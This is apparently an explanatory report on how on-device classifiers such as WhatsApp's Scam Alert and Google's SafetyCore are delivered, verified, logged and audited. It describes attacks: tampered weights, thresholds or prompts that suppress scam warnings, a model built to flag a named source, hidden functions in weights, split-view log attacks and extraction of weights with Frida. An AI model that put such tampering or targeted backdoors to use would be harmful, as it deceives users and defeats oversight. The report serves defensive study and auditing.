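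An ordinary Android app can't currently turn on fs-verity through the public API. Android Developers' *FileIntegrityManager* reference page still mentions protecting a large download as a possible use, but it lists no call for doing so. Android's developers had added one, but Hsieh, in *Move 2 new FileIntegrityManager APIs to @SystemApi*, restricted it to privileged system software out of concern that other apps could slow down storage across the whole phone. Android Developers' *Class android.security.FileIntegrityManager* (2024), a comparison of Android versions from May 2024, lists the call as removed.

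A related feature, dm-verity, protects a whole partition, which is a fixed section of the phone's storage. The Android Open Source Project's *Implement dm-verity* guide describes the chain of checks behind it. Most phones use a key burned into the device to verify the first program that runs at start-up. Each program then verifies the next, up to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel verifies each block of the system partition as it is read.

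A model that ships inside the system partition gets dm-verity's protection automatically. Scam Alert's model does not, because it arrives separately and dm-verity works only on partitions that stay unchanged between system updates.

### Conversion for the phone's chip

Block-by-block checks don't help if the app runs something other than the file it verified. Developers usually convert a trained model before it runs on a phone. One common step is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple 8-bit version, each weight *w* becomes a whole number *q* between −127 and 127:

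*s* = (largest absolute weight) / 127

*q* = round(*w* / *s*)

The phone then uses *s* × *q* in place of *w*. If the largest weight is 1, *s* is about 0.0079. A weight of 0.5 becomes 64, so the phone uses 0.504. A weight of 0.003 becomes 0 and no longer has any effect.

These small errors tend to cancel out, but they can matter for a message near the threshold of 0.90, which corresponds to a *z* of about 2.197. If quantisation lowers a message's *z* from 2.20 to 2.19, its score falls from 0.9002 to 0.8993 and the warning disappears.

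Quantisation also changes the file's hash, so a signature on the original doesn't cover the result. The same is true of pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. Spoczynski and Melara note that every such step requires new hashes and a new signature.

If the publisher converts the model first and signs the result, the phone's check covers the file that runs. Scam Alert appears to work this way, since Meta promises outside researchers the exact model that runs on users' devices. Researchers need that version because tests on an earlier, full-precision one would not settle how the quantised model behaves. A dishonest publisher could even choose weights that make the model behave well at full precision but badly after quantisation.

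A signature check before loading gives less protection when the phone itself converts the model. For example, Apple's Core ML lets an app compile a downloaded model for the device's processors and keep the compiled copy. The publisher's signature covers only the download, so an attacker who can write to the app's folder could alter the compiled copy without changing the signed file.

The app could prevent this by compiling the model from a verified file every time it starts, but this would add a delay. It could also hash the compiled copy and store the hash somewhere better protected. Alternatively, the publisher could compile and sign a version for every combination of chip and operating system, but each version would need its own manifest, and researchers would have to examine each one separately.

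Even without tampering, two phones with the same signed file may calculate slightly different scores. Compilers for different chips can put additions in a different order, which can change the total because computers round after each addition.

### Files that can run code

Loading a model can also be dangerous itself, because some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. PyTorch has traditionally saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores the steps for rebuilding an object. A step can call any function that Python can reach, so loading a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code with the app's full permissions. If an app loaded the file before checking its hash, the attacker's code would run before the check.

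PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that should accept only the steps needed to rebuild weights. In April 2025 its developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a crafted file run code even in that mode. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6 fixed it.

The safetensors format, developed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, contains no instructions. A file begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights. The rest of the file holds the weights, and the app's code supplies the architecture. A safetensors file can still contain harmful weights, and the format includes no signature, so a manifest is still needed.

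An attacker can use a file that contains no instructions to exploit a mistake in the parser, the code that reads the format. Many parsers are written in C or C++, where a wrong size can make a program read or write outside the memory it reserved. In 2025 the developers of llama.cpp, a popular engine for running language models on personal devices, fixed such a bug, CVE-2025-53630. Certain sizes in a model file could make a calculation overflow, and the program would then reserve too little memory.

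For this reason, a device has to check the signature before parsing the file. Scam Alert does this for its model files. The phone has to do a little parsing earlier, to separate the manifest, signature and download addresses in the server's reply, but that is far simpler than parsing a model.

A signature gives no protection if an insider gets a malformed file approved, or if a stranger's message triggers a bug in the inference engine. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* address this with the browser's "rule of 2", under which code may combine at most two of three risks: untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges. Models usually run on memory-unsafe code, so one that processes complex data from strangers must run in a sandbox, a process with very few permissions.

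Chromium considers a model of verified origin as safe as the rest of Chrome's code. It doesn't extend that trust to a model supplied by a website, and a trusted process has to control which operations such a model can use.

The guidelines exempt models that only tokenise text and then calculate a result. By that standard, the input to a text classifier like Scam Alert's would not require a sandbox, but the input to a nudity filter that decodes pictures from strangers would.

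The Chromium project also assumes that anyone who controls part of a model's input can control all of its output. This matters little when the output is a single score, but scam-guard 0.6B also writes an explanation and quotes passages from the message. An app would therefore have to handle the model's output as carefully as the message itself. Even if a sandbox contains an attack on the app, the score can still be wrong.

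### Settings outside the manifest

For an attacker, changing a threshold outside the manifest can work as well as changing the weights. A score reaches the threshold *t* when

*z* ≥ ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

A threshold of 0.90 requires a *z* of about 2.2, and a threshold of 0.99 requires about 4.6. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore suppresses the same warnings as altering the model to subtract 2.4 from every *z*.

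Other small files can have equally large effects. Swapping two entries in the label list could put "likely scam" on ordinary messages and leave it off fraudulent ones. An image classifier depends on a setting for the range of its input pixel values, and a model trained on values from 0 to 1 will give meaningless scores if the app supplies values from 0 to 255.

Small language models also depend on a prompt, the written instructions that accompany each message. Scam-guard 0.6B was trained with a specific prompt and output format, so its makers warn developers not to edit either. Someone who edited the prompt could make the detector less accurate without changing the model file.

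An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model. Spoczynski and Melara point out that a check has to cover the base model, the adapter and the link between them. Otherwise an attacker could combine genuine files that don't belong together, as with the swapped tokenizer.

Scam Alert's server sends phones the files along with a list of "model configurations" for its experiments. Meta describes integrity checks on these configurations but doesn't say whether a configuration can contain a threshold. It is safest for the manifest to list every file that can affect a score and for the app to ignore all others. Settings that rarely change can go into the app's code, which the operating system verifies when it installs the app.

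### When the owner controls the phone

Phone owners who give themselves full administrative control, known as root access, can replace the model, edit the threshold or alter the app so that every check succeeds. Block-by-block verification can't stop them if they control the kernel that performs it. According to the Android guide, software that compromises a phone before the kernel starts will keep its access. A related limit in Chromium is that it doesn't try to hide a model's weights or predictions from the device's owner.

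With an optional feature such as Scam Alert, the greater danger is to the device's owner. If the owner grants root access to another app, that app can write to WhatsApp's private folder and change the model after it is checked but before it is used. Malicious software with this access could also read messages directly, so it would have little need to make the classifier spy on them. It might still suppress the warnings to help a scam succeed.

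Parser bugs and settings outside the manifest are more serious for most users, because an attacker may be able to exploit them from a server without first gaining access to the phone. Controlling the device doesn't protect its owner if the app accepts a harmful setting as genuine.

When scanning is compulsory, the device's owner may be the adversary. Someone with root access can keep messages from reaching the classifier, and hashing the model faster or more often does not prevent this.

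## Public logs and delivery that cannot single out a user

If a government orders a publisher to send one journalist a model that flags the name of a source, no signature check can detect it. Somebody has to compare the model the journalist's phone received with those sent to other phones.

A transparency log makes that comparison possible. It is a public record that its operator can add to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without being noticed. The publisher logs each version before releasing it, and phones refuse any version that isn't in the log. The publisher can still make a special model for the journalist, but would have to log it, leaving a permanent public record.

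Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, which announces logs for Google's Android apps, calls a signature a certificate of origin and a log entry a certificate of intent. A file can have a valid signature even if its publisher never meant to release it, as with an internal test build or a file signed with a stolen key.

The method comes from the web, where Google launched the first log of website certificates in 2013. WhatsApp has kept a log of its users' public encryption keys since 2023. Scam Alert's log, which Meta calls a ledger, builds on that work.

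### How a log proves what it contains

A log usually arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, as fs-verity does with the blocks of a file. For a log of eight model versions, whose entries have the hashes h1 to h8, the tree looks like this:

```
                      root
               /                \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
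     /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
   h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The root depends on every entry and on their order. The operator signs it and publishes it in a short statement called a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. To prove that version 6 is there, the server sends a phone three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The phone works out h6 from the entry it wants to check and then computes

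h56 = H(h5, h6)

h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result matches the signed root, version 6 is in the log. The server could fake a proof for a missing entry only by finding other hashes that lead to the same root, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so its length grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash. Google's first Android app log had 1,797,152 entries when Google archived it. That is between 2^20 and 2^21, so a proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The hashes of all the entries would take more than 57 MB.

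A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose a researcher saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. When the log has eight entries, the operator sends the researcher h5678, and the researcher checks that H(h1234, h5678) equals the new root. If the operator had deleted or altered version 2, the left half of the tree would have a different hash, and the operator could not find a hash to send that would combine with h1234 to give the new root. Other log sizes may need a few more hashes, but the proof stays about as short as an inclusion proof.

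### Two versions of the same log

Both proofs start from a root, so they give little protection if the journalist and the researchers have different roots. In a split-view attack, a dishonest operator shows the public a log with eight entries and shows the journalist's phone a log with a ninth, for the special model. The phone receives a valid inclusion proof for the ninth entry and a valid consistency proof from eight entries to nine, while researchers see a consistent log that doesn't include the special model.

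WhatsApp (2023) presents a signature on each root of its encryption key log as a defence against split views. The signature keeps outsiders from forging a log, but it does not stop WhatsApp from signing two different roots.

*Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, engineers from Cloudflare and WhatsApp, describes two stronger defences. Users can report the roots they have seen to a third party or to each other, which cryptographers call gossip. Alternatively, a third party can sign the roots. A witness signs each root as the operator publishes it, after checking that it has not already signed a different root for the same position in the log. A monitor checks afterwards that the operator built the new tree correctly from the old one. The monitor's check takes more computing, so a phone may already have accepted a faulty root before the monitor finds the fault.

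With a single witness, the operator needs only that witness's help to split the view. A phone could instead require signatures from at least *k* of *n* witnesses. For a split view, the operator needs *k* signatures on each of two roots, or 2*k* in all. An honest witness supplies at most one of these and a corrupt one at most two, so if *c* witnesses are corrupt,

2*k* ≤ (*n* − *c*) + 2*c*, which gives *c* ≥ 2*k* − *n*

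If the phone requires signatures from three of five witnesses, one corrupt witness could be enough to allow a split view, so this is no better than having a single witness. If the phone requires four signatures, the operator has to corrupt three witnesses. Requiring all five would be safest against a split view, but then any one of them could stop updates by going offline.

### The service behind Scam Alert's ledger

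The address Meta gives for inspecting the ledger belongs to the Cloudflare service that audits WhatsApp's log of encryption keys. The key log is updated far more often than a log of models needs to be. WhatsApp gathers changes to users' keys into batches called epochs, each with a number and a new root. It published an epoch every five minutes in 2023 and every 30 seconds by the time of the engineers' talk.

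In *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, Meunier and Galicer explain that Cloudflare first checks that each epoch's number follows the previous one and that its root is new, then adds a timestamp and signs. Later, a separate program rebuilds the changed parts of the tree to verify the step from the old root to the new one. Cloudflare sees only hashes, not phone numbers or keys. Anyone can repeat the verification with a free tool called Plexi.

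The service has broken down at times, but the engineers report no corruption. Galicer and colleagues describe an incident in which WhatsApp's log stopped publishing epochs. The backlog of updates made the next proofs six times larger than usual, which was more than Cloudflare had planned for, and verification fell behind.

Scam Alert has its own section of the service, called a namespace. Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* documentation lists what the service returns for any epoch: the namespace, epoch number, time, a 32-byte digest and Cloudflare's signature. A manifest digest is also 32 bytes, so each epoch in Scam Alert's namespace may hold the digest of one model version. It might instead hold the root of a tree that contains many versions. Meta's overview is compatible with both. If each epoch holds one version's digest, a phone could compare it directly with the manifest digest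 and would not need an inclusion proof.

Cloudflare requires epoch numbers to rise by one, and it doesn't allow a digest to appear twice or the log's owner to publish an epoch again. A return to an old model, which needs a new manifest, therefore appears in the log as a new entry. Cloudflare verifies the changes inside a tree only if the owner chooses to tell it where to find the proofs.

A log's owner can also have a namespace disabled, for example after losing data. The old namespace becomes read-only and the owner can continue in a new one, which a dishonest owner could exploit. Cloudflare's service lists its public namespaces, but the owner chooses whether a namespace is public when creating it. If WhatsApp accepted whatever namespace the server named, Meta could log the journalist's model in one that nobody was watching. The app can prevent this by accepting only a namespace written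 into its code. Meta doesn't say whether the app does this, but researchers can find out by examining it.

### Anonymous downloads

Even if a log has many witnesses, a publisher can still target a user by logging a special model openly and hoping that nobody looks at it. Scam Alert's second defence is to keep Meta's server from knowing whose phone is asking for a model.

A phone's request normally reveals its IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. Scam Alert sends the request through a relay, using a standard called Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP). The phone encrypts the request so that only Meta's server can read it, then sends it to the relay, which forwards it. The server receives the relay's IP address instead of the phone's, so connecting a person with a download would require combining the relay's records with the server's.

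The server still has to turn away requests that don't come from WhatsApp, which would ordinarily mean asking the user to log in. Scam Alert uses anonymous credentials instead. Meta does not give the construction, but a common one uses the same kind of curve arithmetic as Ed25519:

1. The phone, logged in as usual, picks a random number *t* and converts it to a point *P* on the curve. It multiplies *P* by another random number *r* and sends the server *rP*.
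2. The server multiplies this by its secret key *k* and returns *krP*.
3. The phone removes *r*, which leaves *kP*. The pair (*t*, *kP*) is the credential.
4. Later, the phone presents the credential through the relay. The server converts *t* to *P*, multiplies by *k* and checks that the result is the same.

Only the holder of *k* could have produced *kP*, so *kP* shows that the server issued the credential to some WhatsApp user. The server can't identify which one, because it received only *rP* in the first step, and any *t* could have led to that point with a suitable *r*. A dishonest operator could use a different *k* for the journalist's account and recognise the credential later. To rule this out, phones have to check that the server uses the same key for everyone, but Meta's overview doesn't mention such a check.

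The timing of a request can also reveal who sent it. If the journalist turned on Scam Alert at 9:02 and the server received one anonymous request at 9:02, Meta could guess that the journalist sent it. The phone therefore makes its requests at random times.

The content delivery network that supplies the files might see which IP address downloads which file, but the hash check prevents it from substituting another model.

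Meta also says that the request contains nothing that identifies the user. That may become harder to maintain if WhatsApp supports more languages, as Pogorelec reports it plans to do in 2027, because a request that specified a rarely used language would narrow down who had sent it. The phone could avoid this by receiving the whole list of models and choosing one itself, as it already does for experiments.

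Android has used private information retrieval for some downloads. The phone sends an encrypted query, and the server computes the answer without learning which item it has supplied. With a relay, the server knows what it has sent but not to whom. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022) describes an isolated part of Android for features that process sensitive data, such as live captions. These features have no direct internet access and must go through a small open-source app. The app's services include private information retrieval and an ordinary download channel limited to models that are the same for all users. The paper presents that limit as part of the design but describes no public log that would let outsiders confirm it.

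### Experiments and group sizes

In an ordinary experiment with model variants, the company's server assigns users to groups, and the company could be ordered to put one person in a group alone. Scam Alert's server instead sends every phone a list of the available models, and each phone assigns itself to a group using a random number it generates.

The effect on targeting is easy to calculate. Suppose that 50 million people have turned on Scam Alert and that Meta publishes the special model as an experiment for 1% of them. The journalist has a 1% chance of receiving it, and so do all the others, which means that about 500,000 people get it. If phones draw a new random number for every experiment, the publisher can try again. After *n* experiments, the chance that the journalist has received the model at least once is

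1 − 0.99^*n*

This passes 50% at the 69th experiment. By then the publisher would have put 69 suspicious variants in the ledger and sent each to half a million phones.

A publisher could single out a user by shrinking a group or changing its definition until it fitted one person. Meta says the app prevents this with three rules: a group's properties can't change after publication, the group can grow but not shrink, and it must have a minimum size, which Meta doesn't specify. A phone can't count the other members of its group, so it can presumably check only the size or share stated in the configuration it receives. To detect that a group has shrunk, it needs an earlier configuration to compare with, which a newly installed app doesn't have.

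Every experimental model goes into the ledger, but Meta doesn't say that the configurations do. If they don't, the server could answer one request with a list containing only the special model, so the random draw would always pick it. The server could send such a list to someone, but because requests are anonymous, it could not identify which one came from the journalist.

### Cloudflare's two roles

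Cloudflare signs the model manifests and also runs the service that phones and researchers rely on for the ledger. The signature and the ledger therefore depend on the same company, whereas for encryption keys WhatsApp builds the log and Cloudflare checks it. Meta names no other witness for the model ledger to confirm that Cloudflare shows everyone the same record.

Neither company alone could easily target a user. Meta cannot sign a manifest or add a ledger entry without Cloudflare. Cloudflare could sign a false manifest, but phones get their manifests from Meta's server. If the two worked together, by choice or under a court order, they could sign a special manifest and show the matching ledger entry only to the journalist's phone, so researchers inspecting the public ledger would not find it.

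They would still have to recognise the journalist's phone, and whether they could do that on their own depends on who operates the relay. Meta calls it a third-party relay but does not name the operator. Cloudflare offers an OHTTP relay as a product. If Cloudflare also operates the relay for Scam Alert, the same two companies could match an IP address to a request, sign a special model and hide the entry. Otherwise, a third company would have to take part.

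The ledger check could also let Cloudflare single out a phone. If the app looks up the digest directly from Cloudflare, Cloudflare sees the phone's IP address and could give that address a different answer. The app would avoid this if Meta's server sent the signed ledger record with the manifest. Meta does not say which method the app uses.

WhatsApp users can do some of the checking themselves by downloading a report that gives the ledger's namespace and epoch, then looking up that epoch on Cloudflare's site. A journalist who suspected a split view could ask a friend in another country to look up the same epoch. They would need to compare the digests, including the one that the journalist's phone accepted, because both versions of a split ledger could have the same epoch number. Meta does not mention the digest in the report.

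A more dependable remedy would be for the app to require signatures from several witnesses, including some outside the United States. Galicer and colleagues say few organisations audit key logs because the technique is new, there are many incompatible designs, and large logs take substantial resources to check. Size should be a minor obstacle for Scam Alert, because a log with one entry for each version of a model would fit easily on a laptop. WhatsApp's key log, by comparison, had passed epoch 489,000 by September 2024.

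### Google's logs for Android apps

Google runs larger logs for its own Android software. It already had one for Pixel system images, and it promises an entry for every production Google app released after May 1, 2026. Apps last updated before that date do not appear, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*. The logs also cover the parts of Android that Google updates separately from the rest. Billy Lau, a security engineer at Google, told Help Net Security that the company is working to open the logging system to outside developers.

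Each entry has four lines, as in this real one, with the hash shortened:

```
3a1fbc45...
SHA256(APK)
com.google.android.apps.internal.release.buster
496557
```

The first line of each entry is the hash of the whole APK, the package file that Android installs. The other lines give the type of hash, the app's name and its version number. By adding an entry, Google claims that the hash belongs to a version of an official Google app meant for the public. Google keeps the logging process separate from the signing process, so an attacker with a stolen signing key would also have to compromise the logging process.

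The claim is false for this entry. According to Google's *Errata* page, staff published a test package to the production log by mistake on December 4, 2025. As far as Google knows, the package never reached the public. The entry will remain at position 39 in the log for system services. Google presents the mistake as proof that nobody can hide malicious entries, since the company could not delete its own error.

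The entry's survival is consistent with a working log, but it does not prove that Google was unable to delete it, because a company that could delete entries might also have left it there. The safeguard is that anyone who saved a root from after the mistake could detect a deletion with a consistency proof. The episode is also no evidence against a split view, in which Google would leave the public log unchanged and show a different one to a single phone.

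Outside witnesses would help with that, but it is unclear whether Google has any. Its technical overview says it plans to join a public network of witnesses and encourages outsiders to monitor the log in the meantime. But in *Binaries Under Doormats*, project member davek describes the log as already "independently witnessed".

| | Scam Alert's ledger | Google's Android app log |
|---|---|---|
| What an entry covers | All the files in a model's manifest | One app package |
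| Who runs it | Cloudflare, for Meta | Google |
| Outside witness | None named besides Cloudflare | Planned, or already in place |
| Who checks a file against it | The app, before it loads a model | Anyone who uses Google's verification tool |

The last row shows the biggest practical difference. WhatsApp will not load an unlogged model. According to its announcement, Google offers a tool that lets users and researchers check a package, so an unlogged Google app may go unnoticed until one of them checks it.

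Google moved the app log from ECDSA with P-256 to Ed25519 in the third quarter of 2026. The elliptic curve weaknesses reported in December might affect both old and new checkpoints. An attacker who could forge Google's signature could show a victim a false log, but the victim could expose the forgery by comparing roots with someone else.

### SafetyCore's model

Google's logs also have a gap that directly affects on-device classifiers. SafetyCore is an Android system service, introduced in November 2024, that Google Messages uses to detect and blur pictures that contain nudity. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* refers readers to the transparency logs to verify the claims about the SafetyCore package.

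The log entry covers everything inside that package. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found the model by searching what they call the service's downloaded files, which suggests that the model reaches the phone separately from the package. If so, Google could change the model without changing the package or its hash. Two people could then have the same logged version of SafetyCore, but their phones might classify the same picture differently.

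The log for Android's separately updated system parts does not fill the gap, because its entries also hold the hashes of installable packages, according to Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency*. Google's *Private Compute Services* (2021), the open-source app through which Android's isolated features reach the internet, comes closer. Its Protected Download function can check a downloaded resource against a transparency log to make sure that it is the official one from Google. A separately delivered model needs this kind of check, but neither Google's description of the function nor its help page on SafetyCore indicates that SafetyCore uses it.

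There is therefore no public evidence that any log covers SafetyCore's model. If the package contained the model's hash and rejected any other file, the package's log entry would indirectly cover the model too. Google would then have to release a new package for every new model, which would remove much of the benefit of delivering the model separately. Researchers could find out whether this protection exists by examining how SafetyCore decides whether to accept a model.

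### Who reads the log

A log can't prevent attacks unless someone reads it. Google (2025) argues for logging the signatures on machine learning models because anyone can then find signatures on malicious files. Publishers have their own reason to watch the log for forgeries, but if the publisher is the adversary, outsiders have to read it.

In Scam Alert's case, researchers would see a series of digests in the ledger. A digest does not contain the weights, so they also need a copy of every version listed. Missing files for an entry would be a warning sign, but the entry might also be an ordinary experiment that Meta had withdrawn after a day. Frequent experiments would give a dishonest publisher more entries among which to hide a special model.

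Phones may load a version as soon as it is in the ledger, but researchers could need weeks to examine its weights. The app could refuse any model that had been public for less than, say, seven days. This would give researchers a head start, but it would also delay every improvement by a week, while scammers went on using whatever wording the old model missed. Meta describes a check against entries that are too old but none against entries that are too new.

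Reading a log closely does not reveal a hidden function in the model that everyone receives. If the publisher trained that model to react to the source's name, every witness would still sign the same root, and most users would never get a message containing the name.

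## How researchers obtain a model and what they can learn from it

Researchers can use a digest in a public log to identify a model, but not to learn how it behaves. To study its behaviour, they can get the weights from the publisher or copy them from a phone. They can also test the model without obtaining the weights, by feeding pictures or messages through the running app.

### Who receives Scam Alert's weights

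Meta states in its August 2026 overview that it publishes the weights and that outsiders can obtain the exact model that runs on users' devices. But the only published material the overview describes in detail is the hashes in the ledger.

Meta mentions sharing the weights in connection with its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Before the beta test, some researchers received an early build of the app to confirm that no message content left the phone. "Experienced AI/ML researchers" receive the weights to confirm that the model is built only to detect scams. Meta doesn't name these researchers, say how many there are or report what they found.

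The overview doesn't explain where to download the weights or how to apply for them, so it is unclear whether anyone can have them or only people Meta selects. Pogorelec also reports that security researchers can obtain the models and test them, but doesn't describe how.

Meta said in August that it would expand the bounty to cover the models. Researchers would then be able to test the models with their own inputs and report behaviour outside the declared purpose, or systematic ways to evade detection. On the day of the general release, Starks still described the expansion as a plan. About two weeks after the design appeared, Meta's *Payout guidelines* listed rewards of up to $300,000 for some attacks on its confidential computing systems, but no entry mentioned Scam Alert or its model.

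The bounty's general terms, which predate Scam Alert, suggest what conditions researchers might face. Under these terms, Meta decides whether a report describes a security or privacy risk and how much to pay for it, and it rejects reports of ordinary software bugs. A finding that the model flagged one dialect twice as often as another would be important but might not qualify. The terms also allow only invited researchers to access another WhatsApp system, Private Processing.

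Meta gives researchers some legal protection. It waives any terms of service that conflict with research the bounty permits, and promises not to take legal action over violations of its rules that are clearly accidental or in good faith.

Outside researchers do not seem to have published any examination of the weights by the general release. In late October 2026, none of the six most recent posts on Meta's *Bug Bounty blog* was about Scam Alert. The reviews before the beta may have been thorough, but without a published report nobody else can know which messages the reviewers tried or what they would have counted as a failure.

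### Copying a model from a phone

Every phone with Scam Alert turned on has a copy of the model, so a researcher may not need Meta's help to get one. On Android, the researcher would need root access to a test phone to read WhatsApp's private folder, and would then have to find the model among the app's other files.

Model files are fairly easy to recognise because most developers use one of a few inference engines, each with its own file format. Guyomard and colleagues list the signs to look for. A file for TensorFlow Lite, Google's engine for small devices, has the letters "TFL3" after its first four bytes. A file for ExecuTorch has "ET" and two digits in its identifier. Meta (2025) described using ExecuTorch for on-device models in several of its apps, including WhatsApp. That was before Scam Alert, and Meta hasn't said which format the scam model uses.

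An app can make copying harder by encrypting the model or by loading it into memory without storing it. Guyomard and colleagues explain how a researcher with root access can get around both protections. The inference engine needs the model in readable form, so the researcher can copy it as the engine loads it, using a tool such as Frida, which intercepts a program's function calls.

With Scam Alert, the researcher can then use the manifest and the ledger to check that the copy is a version Meta has logged. The same check works for weights that Meta supplies directly, and would expose an attempt to give reviewers a different model from the one on users' phones.

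A copy from one phone covers only the variant that phone has chosen. If an experiment reaches 1% of users, the chance that at least one of 100 test phones selects it is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The server's reply lists all the available models, so a researcher who can read it on a test phone may be able to download the others. In July 2026, Meta published a guide to intercepting the traffic of its mobile apps, which could help if the method also works for WhatsApp.

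### SafetyCore's model file

Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, of the French company Skyld AI, recovered a model this way from SafetyCore, the Android service that detects nudity for Google Messages. They used a Pixel 6 running Android 15. The model was unencrypted, and they recognised it by the TensorFlow Lite marker.

The file stored its weights in quantised form, as 8-bit whole numbers. This is inconvenient for analysis because many methods make tiny changes to the numbers in a calculation. The researchers therefore used a conversion tool to recover approximate values for the original weights. They found no significant difference in how the quantised and converted models behaved.

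The model takes an input of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, which suggests a small colour picture with red, green and blue values for each pixel. It also has a type of connection between layers that is common in image classifiers. The researchers could tell from these two features what kind of data the model processes without running it.

The output was harder to interpret. The model produces four scores, although the feature is only meant to blur pictures that may contain nudity. The model applies the logistic function to each output, so every score is between 0 and 1 and several can be high at once. When the team tried explicit pictures, some of the scores rose above 0.5, while all four stayed below 0.5 for harmless pictures.

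The study doesn't identify the four categories. They might be different kinds of sexual content, or one might be for something else that Google considers sensitive. Extra outputs give researchers something specific to investigate, though they aren't evidence of a hidden purpose. A tester could run sorted sets of pictures of beach scenes, medical subjects, statues and weapons through the model and note which output responds to each set.

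The team also tried model inversion, which means reconstructing examples of the training data from the weights. The usual method starts with a meaningless picture and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise one of the model's scores. If all the training pictures in a category looked alike, as photographs of one person's face do, the result might resemble them. With SafetyCore, the process quickly failed. The researchers think this was because the training pictures in each category were too varied and the categories shared too many features.

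The failure shows that a researcher who has the weights can't necessarily check claims about training data, though another method might succeed. For example, a reviewer with only Scam Alert's weights may be unable to confirm that Meta trained it on nothing but reported scams.

### Testing the models inside TikTok and Instagram

Researchers can also test a model without taking it out of the app. West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024), in *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, studied the image models that TikTok and Instagram run on Android phones. They modified the operating system to record what the apps' functions received and returned, then searched the records for signs of machine learning, such as scores between 0 and 1. After finding a model, they traced how the app turned a picture into scores and put their own pictures through the same steps.

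TikTok's model ran whenever the camera was on, even if the user had not chosen a filter. For each face it estimated an age and a value called "boy_prob", which the researchers took to be the probability that the person was male. To test the model, they placed a phone running TikTok in front of a screen in a dark room and displayed photographs from FairFace, a public collection labelled by age range, sex and ethnicity. Over two weeks, they collected results for 44,903 photographs in which TikTok detected exactly one face.

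The median predicted age for children from 0 to 2 was 13, so an age check that used this model to find children under 13 would miss about half of them. Filming a photograph on a screen may have added some error, but that can't easily explain why the medians were too high for young people and about right from around the age of 40. The model was least certain about a person's sex when the person was Black.

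Instagram's model ran when a user selected a picture or recorded a video for a Reel, the app's short video format. It produced 512 scores, each with a readable name such as "beard", "child" or "great_wall_of_china". To test the scores for facial features, the team generated pictures of faces from eight demographic groups and checked about 89% of the pictures by hand.

They measured accuracy as the chance that a picture with a feature scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 50%. For sunglasses, accuracy was 96% among White men and 82% among Indian women. For braided hair, it was 84% among White men but only 15% among Indian women, whose pictures usually scored higher without braids than with them. The faces were synthetic, so the figures may differ for real photographs.

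The researchers also replaced the background of each face with plain grey and examined scores that should not have depended on the person. The score for the Great Wall of China was highest for Asian women, and the score for nudity was highest for White men. A model can learn such links without anyone intending it if certain people and objects often appear together in its training pictures.

Testing inside an app covers only what the app does during the test. TikTok contained code for detecting beauty, facial expressions and animals, but that code never ran while the team was watching. Both apps also seemed to run fewer functions when Frida was attached, so observing them may have changed their behaviour. A researcher with a separate copy of the model avoids this problem. Neither kind of access shows what the app does with the model's scores, and West and colleagues didn't find that out.

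### What the files show before anyone runs them

The files of a text classifier contain different clues from those of an image model, including the tokenizer's vocabulary. If the vocabulary includes the full name of a small political party, that name was probably common in the text used to build the tokenizer. This is weak evidence about the classifier's purpose, because developers often reuse a tokenizer built from general text. A name's absence is also weak evidence, because the model can still recognise the name from its fragments.

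The input size can show how much of a conversation the model is able to read. A limit of 128 word fragments would fit a few short messages, while a limit of 4,000 could cover weeks of chat. Researchers would still have to examine the app to learn how much of the limit it uses.

The number of outputs limits what the app can distinguish. If the model gives only a single score for "likely scam", that score can rise because of a message's wording, its topic or the name of a person in it, and the app can't tell from the model which of these caused the flag. A second output called "political" would be an obvious warning sign to researchers, but the list of outputs wouldn't show them whether political content raises the scam score.

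Readable labels make a model much easier to examine. For *Impressively Scary* (2025), researchers showed 21 people what the TikTok and Instagram models produce, including Instagram's long list of concepts sorted by score. SafetyCore's four numbers would have meant little to them. Labels can be inaccurate, so West and colleagues tested Instagram's. They matched 87 of the concepts to a public picture collection and found that pictures containing the named object generally scored higher for that concept than pictures without it.

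### Measuring errors

To find out how often Scam Alert is wrong, researchers have to run it on messages they have already labeled as scams or harmless. WhatsApp expects mistaken warnings "every once in a while", according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Rolls Out On-Device Scam Detection With End-to-End Encryption Preserved* (2026), but it gives no error rate. Meta can't tell how many scams the model misses from its counts of warnings and user responses, because a missed scam produces no warning.

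The share of scams among incoming messages matters as much as the model's accuracy. Suppose that 1 in 100 messages from strangers is a scam, and that the model catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of 10,000 messages:

- 100 are scams, and the model flags 90 of them
- 9,900 are harmless, and the model flags 99 of them

More than half of the 189 warnings are then wrong, even though the model correctly classifies 99% of harmless messages. If 1 in 10 messages were a scam, the same model would flag 900 scams and 90 harmless messages, and about 9% of its warnings would be wrong.

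Researchers can also compare how the model treats different groups of users, but small differences take many messages to detect. A researcher needs about 2,300 harmless messages in each of two dialects to have an 80% chance of detecting that the model wrongly flags 2% of messages in one and 1% in the other. A researcher with the weights can run the model on all these messages in seconds. Otherwise, somebody would have to send every message to a test phone from accounts outside the phone's contacts.

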